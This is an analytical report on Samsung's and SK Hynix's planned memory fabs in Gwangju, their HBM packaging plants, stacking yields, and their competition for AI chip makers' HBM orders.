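The 800 trillion won for four fabs averages 200 trillion per fab, compared with 150 trillion at SK Hynix's Yongin complex. Both of SK Hynix's figures include land, buildings and equipment. The company has not explained why a fab in Gwangju would cost a third more than one at Yongin. The Gwangju fab would be built later, with newer and more expensive machines, and it may be larger.

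Samsung's HBM packaging project at Onyang is one example of the split between plant and equipment spending. 박 reported 6 trillion won for the plant and 40 trillion won, or 87% of the total, for equipment. Packaging differs from making wafers, so SK Hynix's own fabs are a better comparison. The 31 trillion won its board has approved for Y1 excludes equipment.

| Plant used as a guide | Building, trillion won | Equipment and other costs, trillion won | Share outside the building | Same share of 800 trillion won |
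|---|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, DRAM fab | 5.3 | About 15 or more | About 74% or more | About 590 or more |
| Average Yongin fab, with Y1's building cost | 31 | 119 | 79% | About 635 |
| Onyang, HBM packaging | 6 | 40 | 87% | About 695 |

The Yongin row is probably the best guide because it covers large new fabs on a new site. By that measure, the four Gwangju buildings would cost about 165 trillion won. Once the buildings were finished, the companies could postpone most of the other 635 trillion, except the part for land, which they need before building.

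They wouldn't have to pay for the buildings all at once either. SK Hynix had spent 4.4 trillion won on Y1 by the end of May 2026 and planned to spend another 7.4 trillion by the end of the year. Y1's first cleanroom is due to open two months later, when the company will have spent less than half of the 31 trillion won. The rest will pay for the second half of the building and the other five cleanrooms.

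One cleanroom at Y1 needs about 12 trillion won of building work and perhaps 20 trillion of equipment, if each of the six gets an equal share. Raising both figures by a third for Gwangju gives a little over 40 trillion won. One company could therefore open a fab and meet the government's target of first production in June 2030 for roughly a tenth of the 400 trillion won it has promised.

A company with an empty fab building has to maintain it and loses the return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere, so it has some reason to fill the space. But an idle building costs far less than idle machines, which lose value quickly as newer ones arrive. In a slump, a sensible memory maker would finish the building and wait to buy the machines.

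### How investors reacted

Samsung's shares fell nearly 5% on 29 June, and SK Hynix's fell 1.7%. The wider market doesn't fully explain these falls, because the Kospi, Korea's main share index, recovered from a loss of as much as 3.4% that day and was rising in the afternoon. The companies' pledges to invest in Gwangju don't fully explain them either, because both promised the same amount and Samsung's shares fell almost three times as far. Samsung had announced a much larger total programme, which may have worried its shareholders more.

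Citigroup liked the plan mainly because the investment should help Korea's chip supply chain, and it recommended makers of chipmaking equipment to clients. That recommendation is safer than it looks, since those firms are already getting orders from Pyeongtaek and Yongin and would do well for several years even if nobody built anything at Gwangju.

The share sale ten days later is better evidence of what investors thought. SK Hynix's shares in Seoul fell 14% between 23 June and 9 July, cutting the amount it could raise from as much as 45 trillion won to about 40 trillion. Some of that fall must reflect the new shares and sector-wide worries about oversupply. Yet buyers in New York paid almost 5% more than the Seoul price, and the receipts rose another 12.8% on their first day (Troise, 2026, *Memory chip giant SK Hynix jumps nearly 13% in Wall Street debut*).

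The prospectus described the southwestern plan. Those buyers either expected AI demand to pay for it or didn't believe that SK Hynix would spend 400 trillion won regardless of demand. The wording of the prospectus supports the second explanation.

### Should anyone read 800 trillion won as a budget?

In that prospectus, SK Hynix called its plans of 29 June "preliminary" and wrote that they still needed internal decisions, talks with the government and board approval. It also warned that it might delay or drop some of its investment plans. Such warnings are partly routine, because investors can sue over what a US prospectus leaves out. But SK Hynix could name a board-approved sum only for Yongin, not for Gwangju.

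It is still reasonable to take the sum seriously, because both companies put it in writing and can afford it at 2026 prices. SK Hynix's capital spending was only about 26% of sales over 2023–2025, well below its own target, so it could spend more without changing its policy. In August, only weeks after announcing the wider plan, its board approved more than 54 trillion won for two other fabs.

The government has treated the planned investment as if the money were on its way. Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan told the meeting in Gwangju that 800 trillion won was equal to five years of the region's economic output, according to *김정관 "800조 반도체 투자…전남·광주 5년치 총생산 규모"* (신, 2026). But much of the money would go to foreign equipment makers without passing through the local economy. Builders' wages and payments to local suppliers would come mainly from the roughly 165 trillion won for the buildings.

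Politics could also change the sum. The leader of the opposition People Power Party called the choice of Honam "arm-twisting", and the law firm Foley & Lardner warns that a later government might want to renegotiate commitments made with the current one. A president less committed to the southwest might let the companies build fewer fabs there, or offer them better terms elsewhere.

The 800 trillion won is best read as an upper limit on what the companies might spend if memory stays profitable into the late 2030s. The first board approval for a Gwangju fab will be a better guide to the budget, and will probably cover the building but not the machines.

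## Turning memory wafers into HBM: the packaging lines

DRAM from a Gwangju fab can't go into an AI accelerator until a packaging plant has stacked the chips into HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix are building new packaging plants in the Chungcheong region, between Seoul and the southwest, and both have sped up the work. In late 2026, wafer supply probably limits HBM output more than packaging capacity does. The difference looks small, though, and a delay at one of the new plants could make packaging the tighter limit in 2028.

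### From wafer to stack

An HBM wafer goes through much the same steps as any other DRAM wafer, except that the fab also etches thousands of narrow holes into each chip and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) will carry signals and power up and down the finished stack. At this stage they don't reach the back of the wafer, because they are only tens of micrometres deep and the wafer is about 775 micrometres thick.

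To expose the other ends, the packaging plant glues the wafer face down to a rigid carrier and grinds away more than nine-tenths of the silicon. The remaining layer is thinner than most human hairs and bends easily. Machines then add metal pads and, in most current HBM, tiny solder bumps where each chip will connect to the next.

The maker tests the chips before stacking them, because one dead chip can ruin a whole stack. It then cuts up the wafer and stacks 12 or 16 good chips on a base chip, which passes data between the stack and the processor. For HBM4, the newest generation, SK Hynix buys base chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while Samsung makes its own. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, twice as many as the previous generation, so the base chip must handle more connections.

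After bonding the chips, the maker seals the stack in resin and tests it again at high temperature and full speed. TSMC or another packaging company then mounts several stacks beside a processor, usually on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. This step is called 2.5D packaging. Stacks also have to pass the customer's own tests before volume orders begin.

The HBM4 standard allows a stack to be 775 micrometres tall, about the thickness of a single wafer before grinding. A 16-layer stack contains 17 chips, including the base, which leaves an average of about 45 micrometres for each chip and the joint beneath it. The way a company joins the chips therefore affects how many layers it can add.

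### How the two companies bond the chips

Samsung puts insulating film between each pair of chips and presses them together with heat. The film softens, flows around the solder bumps and hardens. This method, thermal compression with non-conductive film, holds thin chips flat while they bond. But pressing each layer separately is slow, and too much pressure can crack a chip.

SK Hynix stacks the chips, heats the whole stack to melt all the solder together, and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. The company calls this mass reflow with moulded underfill. The process handles many stacks at once, and the resin carries heat away well, which matters because a hot DRAM chip loses its charge faster. The main difficulty is that thin chips can warp in the oven. For 12-layer stacks, SK Hynix added a step that briefly heats and fixes each chip in place before the solder melts.

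Hybrid copper bonding would eliminate the solder. The maker polishes two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, then presses them together so that copper meets copper and insulator meets insulator. Samsung is developing a version called Cube-H for stacking chips in 3D packages, with connections no more than 6 micrometres apart, according to *삼성전자, 온양서 '패키징 승부수'…HBM·파운드리 동시 강화* (박, 2026). If solder bumps are 30 micrometres apart, Cube-H could fit 25 times as many connections into the same area. Samsung is also working on Cube-T, which uses thermal compression.

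In HBM, the space saved between layers may matter more than the number of connections. If each solder joint adds 10 micrometres of height, removing 16 of them would free 160 micrometres, about a fifth of the permitted height. The maker could use that space to add layers or to keep the chips thicker and less fragile. Heat would also escape more easily without resin between the chips.

But a speck of dust can hold two polished surfaces apart and ruin many connections at once. A hybrid bonding line therefore needs cleaner air and more polishing equipment than a solder line, and is likely to produce more defective stacks at first. Samsung is still researching the method at its packaging laboratory in Yokohama, which Lee Jae-yong visited on 1 November.

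### The cost of small losses

If each layer in a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of bonding properly, and one failure ruins the stack, the chance that the whole stack works is 0.99 to the 12th power, or about 89%. The table shows how quickly losses grow with more layers or a slightly lower success rate.

| Success per layer | Good 12-layer stacks | Chips used per good 12-layer stack | Good 16-layer stacks | Chips used per good 16-layer stack |
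|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 13.5 | 85% | 18.8 |
| 98% | 78% | 15.3 | 72% | 22.1 |

Raising the success rate per layer from 98% to 99% gives a company 13% more good 12-layer stacks, or 18% more good 16-layer stacks, from the same wafers. Without that improvement, it would need a substantial part of a new fab to make as many. For nine out of ten 16-layer stacks to be good, more than 99.3% of layers must succeed.

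Real losses are less regular than this. Makers include spare TSVs to route signals around some faults, while a badly set oven could spoil many stacks at once. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix publishes its yields, so these percentages only illustrate the arithmetic.

If a wafer provides 400 usable HBM chips, a plausible round number that neither company has confirmed, and each layer is stacked successfully 99% of the time, the wafer makes about 29 good 12-layer stacks. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra uses eight stacks. On these assumptions, 10,000 wafers a month would supply memory for about 37,000 of those GPUs, or 33,000 if the success rate per layer fell to 98%.

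### How many more wafers HBM needs

Micron has told investors that HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits, and that it expects a higher ratio for HBM4. SK Hynix's 2024 estimate of at least twice the capacity is consistent with Micron's figure. Three is the better figure for current HBM, although each company's ratio depends on its chip designs and yields.

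Stacking losses explain only a small part of the difference. Even if each layer has a 98% chance of bonding successfully, a maker of 12-layer stacks uses only 27% more chips than it would if no stacks failed. Most of the extra wafers are needed because HBM chips are larger, to fit TSVs and the circuits for so many data lines, and because more chips must be made to replace those that fail before stacking. Better bonding will therefore reduce the number of extra wafers but can't eliminate the need for them.

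The penalty also affects people who never buy an AI accelerator. If a company that makes 100,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM a month moves 30,000 of them to HBM, it loses 30% of its ordinary DRAM and gains only as many bits of HBM as 10,000 ordinary wafers would have held. Its total output in bits falls by 20%, even though every machine is still running. Phone makers, PC makers and buyers of memory for server CPUs then have to compete for the remaining ordinary DRAM.

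If Korea doubled its DRAM wafers and used all the extra ones for HBM, it would get only a third more bits at Micron's ratio. A Gwangju fab that made only ordinary DRAM could still help AI companies, because its owner could then switch wafers in an older fab to HBM.

### Samsung's Line 5 at Onyang

Samsung's biggest HBM packaging project is Line 5, its fifth plant at the Onyang campus in Asan. For 35 years the campus mainly assembled and tested ordinary memory, according to 이 (2026), in *[메가 프로젝트 첫 삽]'범용 조립'서 'AI 메모리 심장'으로…온양에 모인 삼성의 카드*. Line 5 will stack, bond and test next-generation HBM.

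Construction started in September 2026, according to *삼성 113조 아산 투자 첫발…온양에 HBM 패키징 5라인* (정, 2026), which made Line 5 the first part of the megaprojects to get under way. Builders were still working on the foundations when President Lee and Lee Jae-yong attended the official ground-breaking on 12 November. The plant will have about 31,000 square metres of cleanroom on three floors. It will expand the campus's floor space from 270,000 to about 420,000 square metres, according to *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (Lee, 2026).

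Samsung aims to open Line 5 in June 2028, a year earlier than it first planned. In July it intended to break ground in October and start production in 2029, according to *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* (Wang, 2026). Starting a month early accounts for very little of the year saved, so most of it has to come from building and equipping the plant faster. The new schedule of 21 months is ambitious but not outlandish, since SK Hynix allowed about as long for its packaging plant in Cheongju. As with a wafer fab, the plant won't reach full output on the day it opens.

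Reuters' *South Korea’s Lee says Samsung chip packaging expansion to spur $30 billion* (2026) reports that 40 trillion of the project's 46 trillion won is for equipment, which President Lee described as investment that would follow the building. Samsung will install the equipment in stages.

Forty trillion won seems too much for one packaging plant of this size. That is almost 1.3 billion won, or about $960,000, per square metre of cleanroom. It is also about twice SK Hynix's budget for all of M15X, a wafer fab, and wafer fabs generally need more expensive machines. Lee refers to new HBM production "lines" at Onyang, in the plural. The most likely explanation is that the 40 trillion won also covers later lines, or several rounds of new machines over many years. The 6 trillion won for a building already under construction is much more certain than the rest.

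Line 5 will create only about 700 permanent jobs, although an average of 3,400 people a day will work on its construction. An expensive, highly automated plant can employ few people, so the Gwangju fabs may also create few permanent jobs, even though politicians there have promoted them partly as a source of employment.

### How Asan shortened the permits

The city of Asan says that it finished the permits in three months and that permits for a project like this usually take about ten. On 13 July it set up a task force under the deputy mayor, with staff from 29 city divisions. Officials then worked on the factory expansion approval and the building permit in parallel. They held joint reviews while consulting Samsung, the province and the regional environmental office, so that none had to wait for another to finish.

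The city granted both permits on 26 August, just over six weeks after it formed the task force. The city's three-month figure must therefore include earlier preparation or the time before work started on site. Officials saved months by doing the steps together, and nothing in 정's account suggests that they skipped the reviews.

Officials in Gwangju could copy the method, and President Lee has promised similar help there, but it wouldn't make the air force leave any sooner.

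### Samsung Electronics' 60 trillion won and the group's 144 trillion

Reports of the ceremony also included a total of 144 trillion won, which covers four Samsung companies in Chungcheong and is mostly unrelated to HBM. The table's July figures come from The Korea Times' *Samsung, SK hynix to build HBM packaging fabs in Chungcheong region* (2026), and the November figures from 박.

| Company | Main investment | July, trillion won | November, trillion won |
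|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | HBM packaging | 56 | 60 |
| Samsung Display | Screens | 67 | 67 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Boards for AI chip packages | 8 | 8 |
| Samsung SDI | Batteries | 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 140 | 144 |

Samsung Electronics' share rose by 4 trillion won between July and November, while the Onyang budget stayed at 46 trillion. The extra money must be for other sites in the region, most likely Cheonan. It raises the total outside Onyang from 10 trillion won to 14 trillion.

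Samsung Electro-Mechanics' 8 trillion won also matters to AI chips because the company makes package substrates, the boards beneath a processor and its HBM that connect them to the rest of a server. The company started building a new plant in Sejong in October, after large technology companies asked for earlier deliveries, and plans to begin mass production there in September 2028. A shortage of these boards could delay accelerators even if HBM makers have enough stacks.

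### Cheonan and the move to Vietnam

Samsung already does more advanced packaging at Cheonan, next to Asan. The site handles wafer-level packaging, in which machines add connections before the wafer is cut into chips. Samsung is phasing out the packaging of Exynos phone processors there and reusing the equipment for HBM, according to *Samsung's Cheonan plant reallocates packaging capacity from Exynos to HBM* (Tsai, 2026).

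Conversion is the quickest way for Samsung to stack more HBM before Line 5 opens, because the cleanroom and some of the machines are already in place. But the company will eventually run out of Exynos equipment to convert, and it has to find somewhere else to package the phone chips.

Samsung is making more room for HBM in Korea by sending simpler work abroad. 신 (2026) reported in *삼성, 국내는 HBM·해외는 범용 메모리···후공정 역할 재편* that from 2027 the company will move final testing of ordinary memory in stages to a plant in Thai Nguyen, Vietnam, and concentrate its Korean sites on HBM. The plan makes sense because Samsung is short of skilled packaging engineers and cleanroom space, but it means that some of Korea's new HBM capacity will replace other work instead of adding to it.

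### SK Hynix in Cheongju

SK Hynix's main new packaging plant is P&T7 (P&T is short for "package and test") in Cheongju. It will turn DRAM from the nearby M15X fab into finished HBM. On 22 July the board raised the construction budget to 7.09 trillion won so that the cleanroom could open sooner, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, AI 메모리 증설 속도전…청주 P&T7 건설 투자 확대*.

Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion* that the total budget stayed at 19 trillion won, so SK Hynix has moved money within the budget towards construction. The building now accounts for 37% of the budget, compared with 13% at Onyang. This is another reason to suspect that Samsung's 40 trillion won covers much more than the first set of machines.

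P&T7 was due to be finished by the end of 2027 even before the board decided to speed it up. M15X opened its first cleanroom in October 2025, so until P&T7 opens, SK Hynix has to package any HBM from M15X's early wafers on older lines in Cheongju and Icheon. It can also sell some of that DRAM unstacked, which makes the gap between the two openings less costly.

SK Hynix chief executive Kwak No-jeong said in July that the company would spend 20 trillion won on advanced packaging in Cheongju, including P&T7. P&T7's budget leaves about 1 trillion won of that for improvements elsewhere in the city. The company is also building a packaging plant in Indiana.

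### Amkor in Gwangju

Amkor is expanding its packaging campus in Gwangju, where it has operated since the 1990s. It plans to invest 3 trillion won by 2031, three times what it promised in June, and employ about 2,000 people. Amkor will finish two buildings in the second half of 2027 and two more in the first half of 2028, and start production in stages, according to 황 (2026), in *앰코, 광주에 3조원 투자⋯서남권 반도체 메가프로젝트 본격 시동*.

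Amkor's expansion was the first chip investment in the southwestern plan to reach construction, well ahead of the four fabs. The industry ministry announced the ground-breaking on 19 October, while Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026), drawing on Amkor's blog, dates it to 29 October.

Nvidia is helping to pay for the plant through a $1.3 billion agreement to make advance payments for Amkor's expansion in South Korea. Some of that money (about 1.7 trillion won at November's exchange rate) may go to Amkor's other Korean site, in the Songdo district of Incheon. The agreement is stronger evidence of demand than a memorandum of understanding, because a customer is putting up money before the plant is built.

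An investor report, 金融界's *AI智能体狂潮传导至先进封装! 英伟达加码Amkor(AMKR.US)产能，30亿美元合作打开增长空间* (2026), describes this deal as an expansion of 2.5D and 3D packaging, in which Amkor joins processors to HBM made by other companies. Amkor won't make the HBM stacks itself under the deal. Evertiq lists 2.5D work at Songdo but not among Gwangju's existing capabilities. The ministry says the new Gwangju buildings are for AI and high-performance computing. Amkor could add 2.5D work there or use the buildings for other steps.

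Amkor's project is weak evidence that Samsung and SK Hynix will build their fabs. Amkor owns its site and doesn't need the air base, and Nvidia's orders give it a reason to expand even if no memory fab opens in Gwangju.

| Plant | Work | Budget, trillion won | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Line 5, Onyang | HBM stacking, bonding and testing | 46 for the Onyang project | June 2028 |
| Samsung, Cheonan | HBM packaging, partly with converted Exynos equipment | Part of the 14 outside Onyang | Conversion under way |
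| SK Hynix P&T7, Cheongju | HBM packaging and testing | 19 | By the end of 2027 |
| Amkor, Gwangju | Packaging for AI and high-performance processors | 3 by 2031 | In stages from late 2027 |

### Do wafers or packaging limit HBM?

The price of ordinary DRAM is the best evidence that wafers are scarce. If the two companies had spare DRAM wafers that they couldn't package as HBM, they could sell them as ordinary memory, which would help hold down prices. Instead, revenue from standard DDR memory rose 500% in a year when the number of DRAM bits shipped barely grew.

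SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won made a similar point in July. He expected memory supply to barely grow in 2027 while demand rose by at least 50–60%, and said the company was trying to build wherever it could. Chey benefits when customers expect a shortage, but Samsung has described the market similarly. By October, it had agreed on its HBM volumes for 2027, and customers were still asking for more.

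None of this proves that the packaging lines have spare capacity. A company with full HBM lines would also sell its remaining wafers as ordinary DRAM, and could charge high prices for them in a shortage. Samsung and SK Hynix are paying to open packaging plants early and to move other work out of existing ones, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected those lines to sit idle. Neither company publishes how much of its packaging capacity it uses.

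More packaging alone would help the memory makers only to a limited extent, because each extra bit of HBM would displace about three bits of ordinary DRAM, which customers also need and will pay record prices for. More wafers would let the companies make more of both. Wafers are therefore the tighter limit for now, though a single company may sometimes have too few packaging machines for the HBM it wants to make.

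The balance could change as the new fabs open. SK Hynix expects Y1 to produce wafers in volume in the fourth quarter of 2027, around the time P&T7 should be ready. Samsung's P5 could do so early in 2028, several months before Line 5 opens. If Line 5 is late, Samsung could make ordinary DRAM at P5 in the meantime, but AI chip makers would have to wait for the extra HBM.

Packaging shouldn't delay production in Gwangju if the companies plan for it. On current schedules, a packaging plant takes about 20 months to build, so they could start one in autumn 2028 and have it ready by June 2030, the government's target for first wafers. The plant doesn't need to be in Gwangju, since finished wafers are light and valuable enough to send by lorry to Onyang or Cheongju.

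## Winning orders from AI chip makers

A memory maker can sell HBM to an AI chip maker only after the customer has tested and approved it. Samsung passed Nvidia's HBM3E tests late and so missed most of that generation, but it recovered in 2026 with HBM4, the current generation. Samsung and SK Hynix have both sold all the HBM they can make in 2027, so their market shares that year will depend mainly on how much each can produce. The Gwangju fabs will open too late to affect HBM4 or its successor, HBM4E.

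### From sample to contract

The memory maker first sends sample stacks to the customer for testing, which the industry calls qualification. The customer's engineers check speed, power use and heat, testing each stack alone and then beside the processor, because some faults appear only there. If a stack fails, the memory maker changes the design or the manufacturing process and sends new samples, which can take months.

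SK Hynix finished supplying HBM4E samples in the second quarter of 2026. In late October, HBM4E was still being developed and qualified on customers' timetables, according to *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행* (박, 2026).

Price and volume talks run alongside the tests and usually end in the autumn before the year they cover. SK hynix (2025) announced on 29 October 2025 that it had completed its HBM supply talks for 2026. It had finished the 2027 talks by 28 October 2026 (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). Once talks end, the memory maker knows how many wafers to set aside. Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*, a summary of the company's 2025 results call, calls this an "order-first, produce-later model".

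In October 2025 SK Hynix signed a letter of intent with OpenAI to supply HBM for Stargate, a $500 billion American data centre venture. OpenAI asked for more than twice the world's HBM production capacity at the time, measured in wafers, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). No supplier could have delivered that much, and a letter of intent, unlike an order, doesn't normally oblige the customer to buy.

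### The cost of passing late

SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3E in March 2024. Samsung did not confirm that it was supplying HBM3E to Nvidia until 30 October 2025, according to Financial News' *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025). Samsung started shipping HBM4 in volume in February 2026. HBM3E was therefore the newest HBM on sale for about 23 months, and 19 of those had passed when Samsung confirmed it was supplying Nvidia.

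A late supplier keeps losing sales even after its product is ready, because its rivals have already agreed on volumes with the customer for the year. The customer has little reason to reopen those agreements unless it needs more memory. By the time the next round of talks starts, the rivals are sending samples of the next generation. The late supplier can still sell the older product, often for a year or more, but not at the peak price.

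SK Hynix had a similar problem with HBM4, but at a much better time. It planned to start shipping in late 2025. In June 2026, TrendForce reported that SK Hynix had struggled to align the memory's data signals, which delayed qualification and pushed full volume production into the third quarter. In the meantime, the company moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM for servers and phones, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026).

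That probably cost SK Hynix little, because ordinary DRAM was expensive in 2026. Finance chief Kim Woo-hyun said in October that higher HBM4 prices for 2027 would narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which implies that HBM had been less profitable. Nvidia had also adjusted the production schedule for Rubin, the GPU that uses HBM4, which probably gave SK Hynix more time to catch up.

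### How Samsung lost Nvidia and won it back

Each company has led the HBM market before. SK Hynix developed the first HBM with the American chip designer AMD in 2013. Samsung led the next generation, HBM2, which it began mass-producing in 2016. SK Hynix was first again with HBM3 in 2022, when Nvidia used it in the H100, the GPU many AI companies bought after ChatGPT appeared.

Samsung then had trouble with Nvidia's tests. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Samsung's HBM ran too hot and used too much power. Micron, the third HBM supplier, was selling HBM3E to Nvidia by then. Samsung used much of its HBM capacity to supply other chip developers (Nam, 2026, *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung*).

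By October 2025 Samsung was selling HBM3E to Nvidia and had shipped HBM4 samples. Its HBM sales volume had grown more than 80% in one quarter, according to Financial News' *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics Completes Development of HBM4 and Ships Samples* (2025).

Samsung's HBM4 took several more months to show up clearly in its results. *Samsung postQ snapshot* (Rupani, 2026) described HBM as still a weak spot in the first quarter of 2026. But in the third quarter, HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the previous quarter and made up 60% of Samsung's HBM sales, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. SK Hynix didn't expect HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in its own sales until the fourth quarter.

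| Generation | Supply to Nvidia | Supply to others |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3, from 2022 | SK Hynix first | Samsung supplied AMD |
| HBM3E, from 2024 | SK Hynix and Micron first; Samsung confirmed in October 2025 | Samsung sold to all its HBM customers by October 2025 |
| HBM4, from 2026 | Samsung from the first quarter; SK Hynix at full volume from the third | Samsung is a preferred supplier for AMD's MI455X |
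| HBM4E, from 2027 | Samsung and SK Hynix have supplied samples to customers | Buyers not announced |

*엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) reported talk in mid-November that Rubin's volume shipments would slip to the first half of 2027 because of faulty circuit boards and HBM shortages. Two weeks later, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, its fastest production ramp so far.

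박 (2026) calculates in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that 1,000 racks need 576,000 HBM4 stacks, since each rack has 72 GPUs with eight stacks each. If each wafer yields 29 good 12-layer stacks, which is plausible, that takes roughly 20,000 wafers a month.

### HBM market shares

| Period | Measured by | Basis | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Counterpoint | Shipments | 62% | 17% | 21% |
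| Q1 2026 | Counterpoint | Revenue | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | Counterpoint | Revenue | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Q3 2026 | Bernstein, estimated from exports | Revenue | $7.6 billion | $8.7 billion | No figure |
| 2027 | UBS forecast | Bits shipped | 39% | 41% | No figure |

Micron's 2026 shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), which notes that the second-quarter figures add up to 101%. Samsung gained 12 points that quarter, mostly from SK Hynix and the rest from Micron.

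Bernstein's figures show Samsung overtaking SK Hynix in the third quarter, but this is less certain than they suggest. The investment bank used regional export statistics, counting HBM from South Chungcheong as Samsung's and HBM from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi as SK Hynix's. Exports from SK Hynix's regions almost doubled in September, the last month of the quarter, so a small difference in timing could change the result.

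Bernstein and Counterpoint also differ on the second quarter. Bernstein's growth rates, 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK Hynix, imply that SK Hynix was only about 5% ahead, while Counterpoint had it about 50% ahead. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares leaves SK Hynix about 25% ahead in the third quarter. Samsung would then have roughly 37% of the market if Micron's revenue stayed flat.

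That fits what Samsung told investors on 29 October, which was that it believed it had met its goal of matching its HBM share to its share of all DRAM, about 38%. If Bernstein were right and Micron had kept 18% of the market, Samsung's share would have been about 44%, and it would have had good reason to claim more. SK Hynix therefore probably still led in the third quarter, but by much less than a year earlier.

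The forecasts for 2027 favour Samsung. Counterpoint expects it to become the largest HBM supplier that year because customers have responded well to its HBM4, ifeng reported. But the gap in the UBS forecast is only two points, and one delayed product could reverse it.

### Who buys from whom

SK Hynix depends much more on Nvidia than Samsung does. Macquarie estimates that Nvidia buys about 65% of SK Hynix's HBM, according to Nam. KB Securities expects Nvidia to buy 35% of Samsung's HBM in 2027, with Google, Amazon, AMD and others buying the rest. JPMorgan expects SK Hynix to supply 54% of the HBM Nvidia receives from the three main makers in 2026.

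TrendForce estimates that Nvidia accounts for 58% of global HBM demand in 2026, down from 66% in 2025. Combined with the Macquarie and JPMorgan estimates, this implies that SK Hynix supplies about 48% of all HBM this year, close to Counterpoint's figure for the second quarter.

Samsung's wider customer base originally reflected its trouble winning orders from Nvidia. It could now be an advantage, because Google and Amazon are designing more of their own AI processors. KB analyst Kim Dong-won says Google and AMD are Samsung's largest HBM customers. Morgan Stanley expects Google to account for 36% of HBM demand in 2027, almost as much as Nvidia at 37.3%. TrendForce puts Nvidia's share at 58% in 2026. That would be a large drop for one year, so Morgan Stanley and TrendForce probably count demand differently.

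Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive seems a weak reason to expect customers to spread their orders much more widely soon, though some analysts expect them to. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled over the year to its latest quarter, and its customers can't quickly move their software to other processors. The growth of Google's chips is better evidence that Samsung could win more orders, because it began before Huang left.

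For now, memory makers have more bargaining power over prices than AI chip makers do. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% this quarter as memory prices rise, according to 이 (2026), in *[글로벌 이슈K] "엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter. AI chip makers facing these prices will buy from any supplier whose memory passes their tests, so a supplier that passes late can now recover faster than Samsung did in 2024.

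### Has Samsung's "one roof" brought it orders?

Samsung can make an AI processor, make the HBM and join the two in one package. SK Hynix can't make advanced processors, so its customers usually go to TSMC for the processor and the final packaging. In principle, Samsung can save a customer time and resolve faults that two suppliers might blame on each other.

The largest such deal is with Broadcom, which helps Google develop its AI processors. In July 2026 Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum of understanding on memory and contract chipmaking that they expect to be worth more than $200 billion over five years. That averages $40 billion a year, a little under a seventh of Samsung's annualized third-quarter DRAM revenue. But a memorandum isn't a firm order, and the total doesn't show how much is for contract chipmaking.

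Samsung has also discussed making processors for Nvidia. When its chip chief Jun Young-hyun met Huang in Seoul on 8 June, they talked about HBM4E, plans up to HBM5 and Samsung possibly making a chip called the Groq LP40, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026). These were negotiations rather than orders, and the clearest order for the whole combination is an older one from Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company that buys far fewer chips than Nvidia or Google.

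The strongest evidence against the one-roof argument concerns the base chip at the bottom of an HBM stack. Samsung told investors that yields on its own HBM4 base chip were the best its contract chipmaking business had achieved so early in production, which may have helped it ship early. In August, Shaik (2026) wrote in *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips* that Samsung could beat its rivals to supply a custom HBM for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra.

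By October, however, Samsung had reportedly agreed to Nvidia's request to have TSMC make the base chips for that memory (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*). If so, the most important HBM customer wants Samsung's memory without a part that Samsung says makes it special. Samsung has won its recent HBM orders mainly because its HBM4 passed the tests while customers were short of memory.

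### What SK Hynix's record and its work with TSMC are worth

SK Hynix calls itself a priority supplier to its main customers, and the events of 2026 mostly support that claim. The company was late with HBM4, but JPMorgan still expects it to supply more than half of Nvidia's HBM for the year. Nvidia already knew SK Hynix could deliver in volume and was still buying HBM3E while it waited for HBM4.

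Despite its good record, SK Hynix lost eight percentage points of the HBM market in one quarter. On its October conference call, the company stressed that HBM4 yields had beaten the original target, as 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, reported. Those yields should help it supply more chips from the same wafers, but it gave no percentages for outsiders to check.

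SK Hynix had the problem with data signals even though it buys its HBM4 base chips from TSMC. But buying from TSMC gives it experience with a base chip from the manufacturer Nvidia apparently prefers for custom HBM. If Samsung also uses TSMC, SK Hynix will keep some of that experience but lose its exclusive advantage.

Micron can limit what either Korean company gains from these arguments, because a customer with three qualified suppliers is less exposed when one fails. But Micron has about a fifth of the HBM market, so it can't replace a large Korean supplier.

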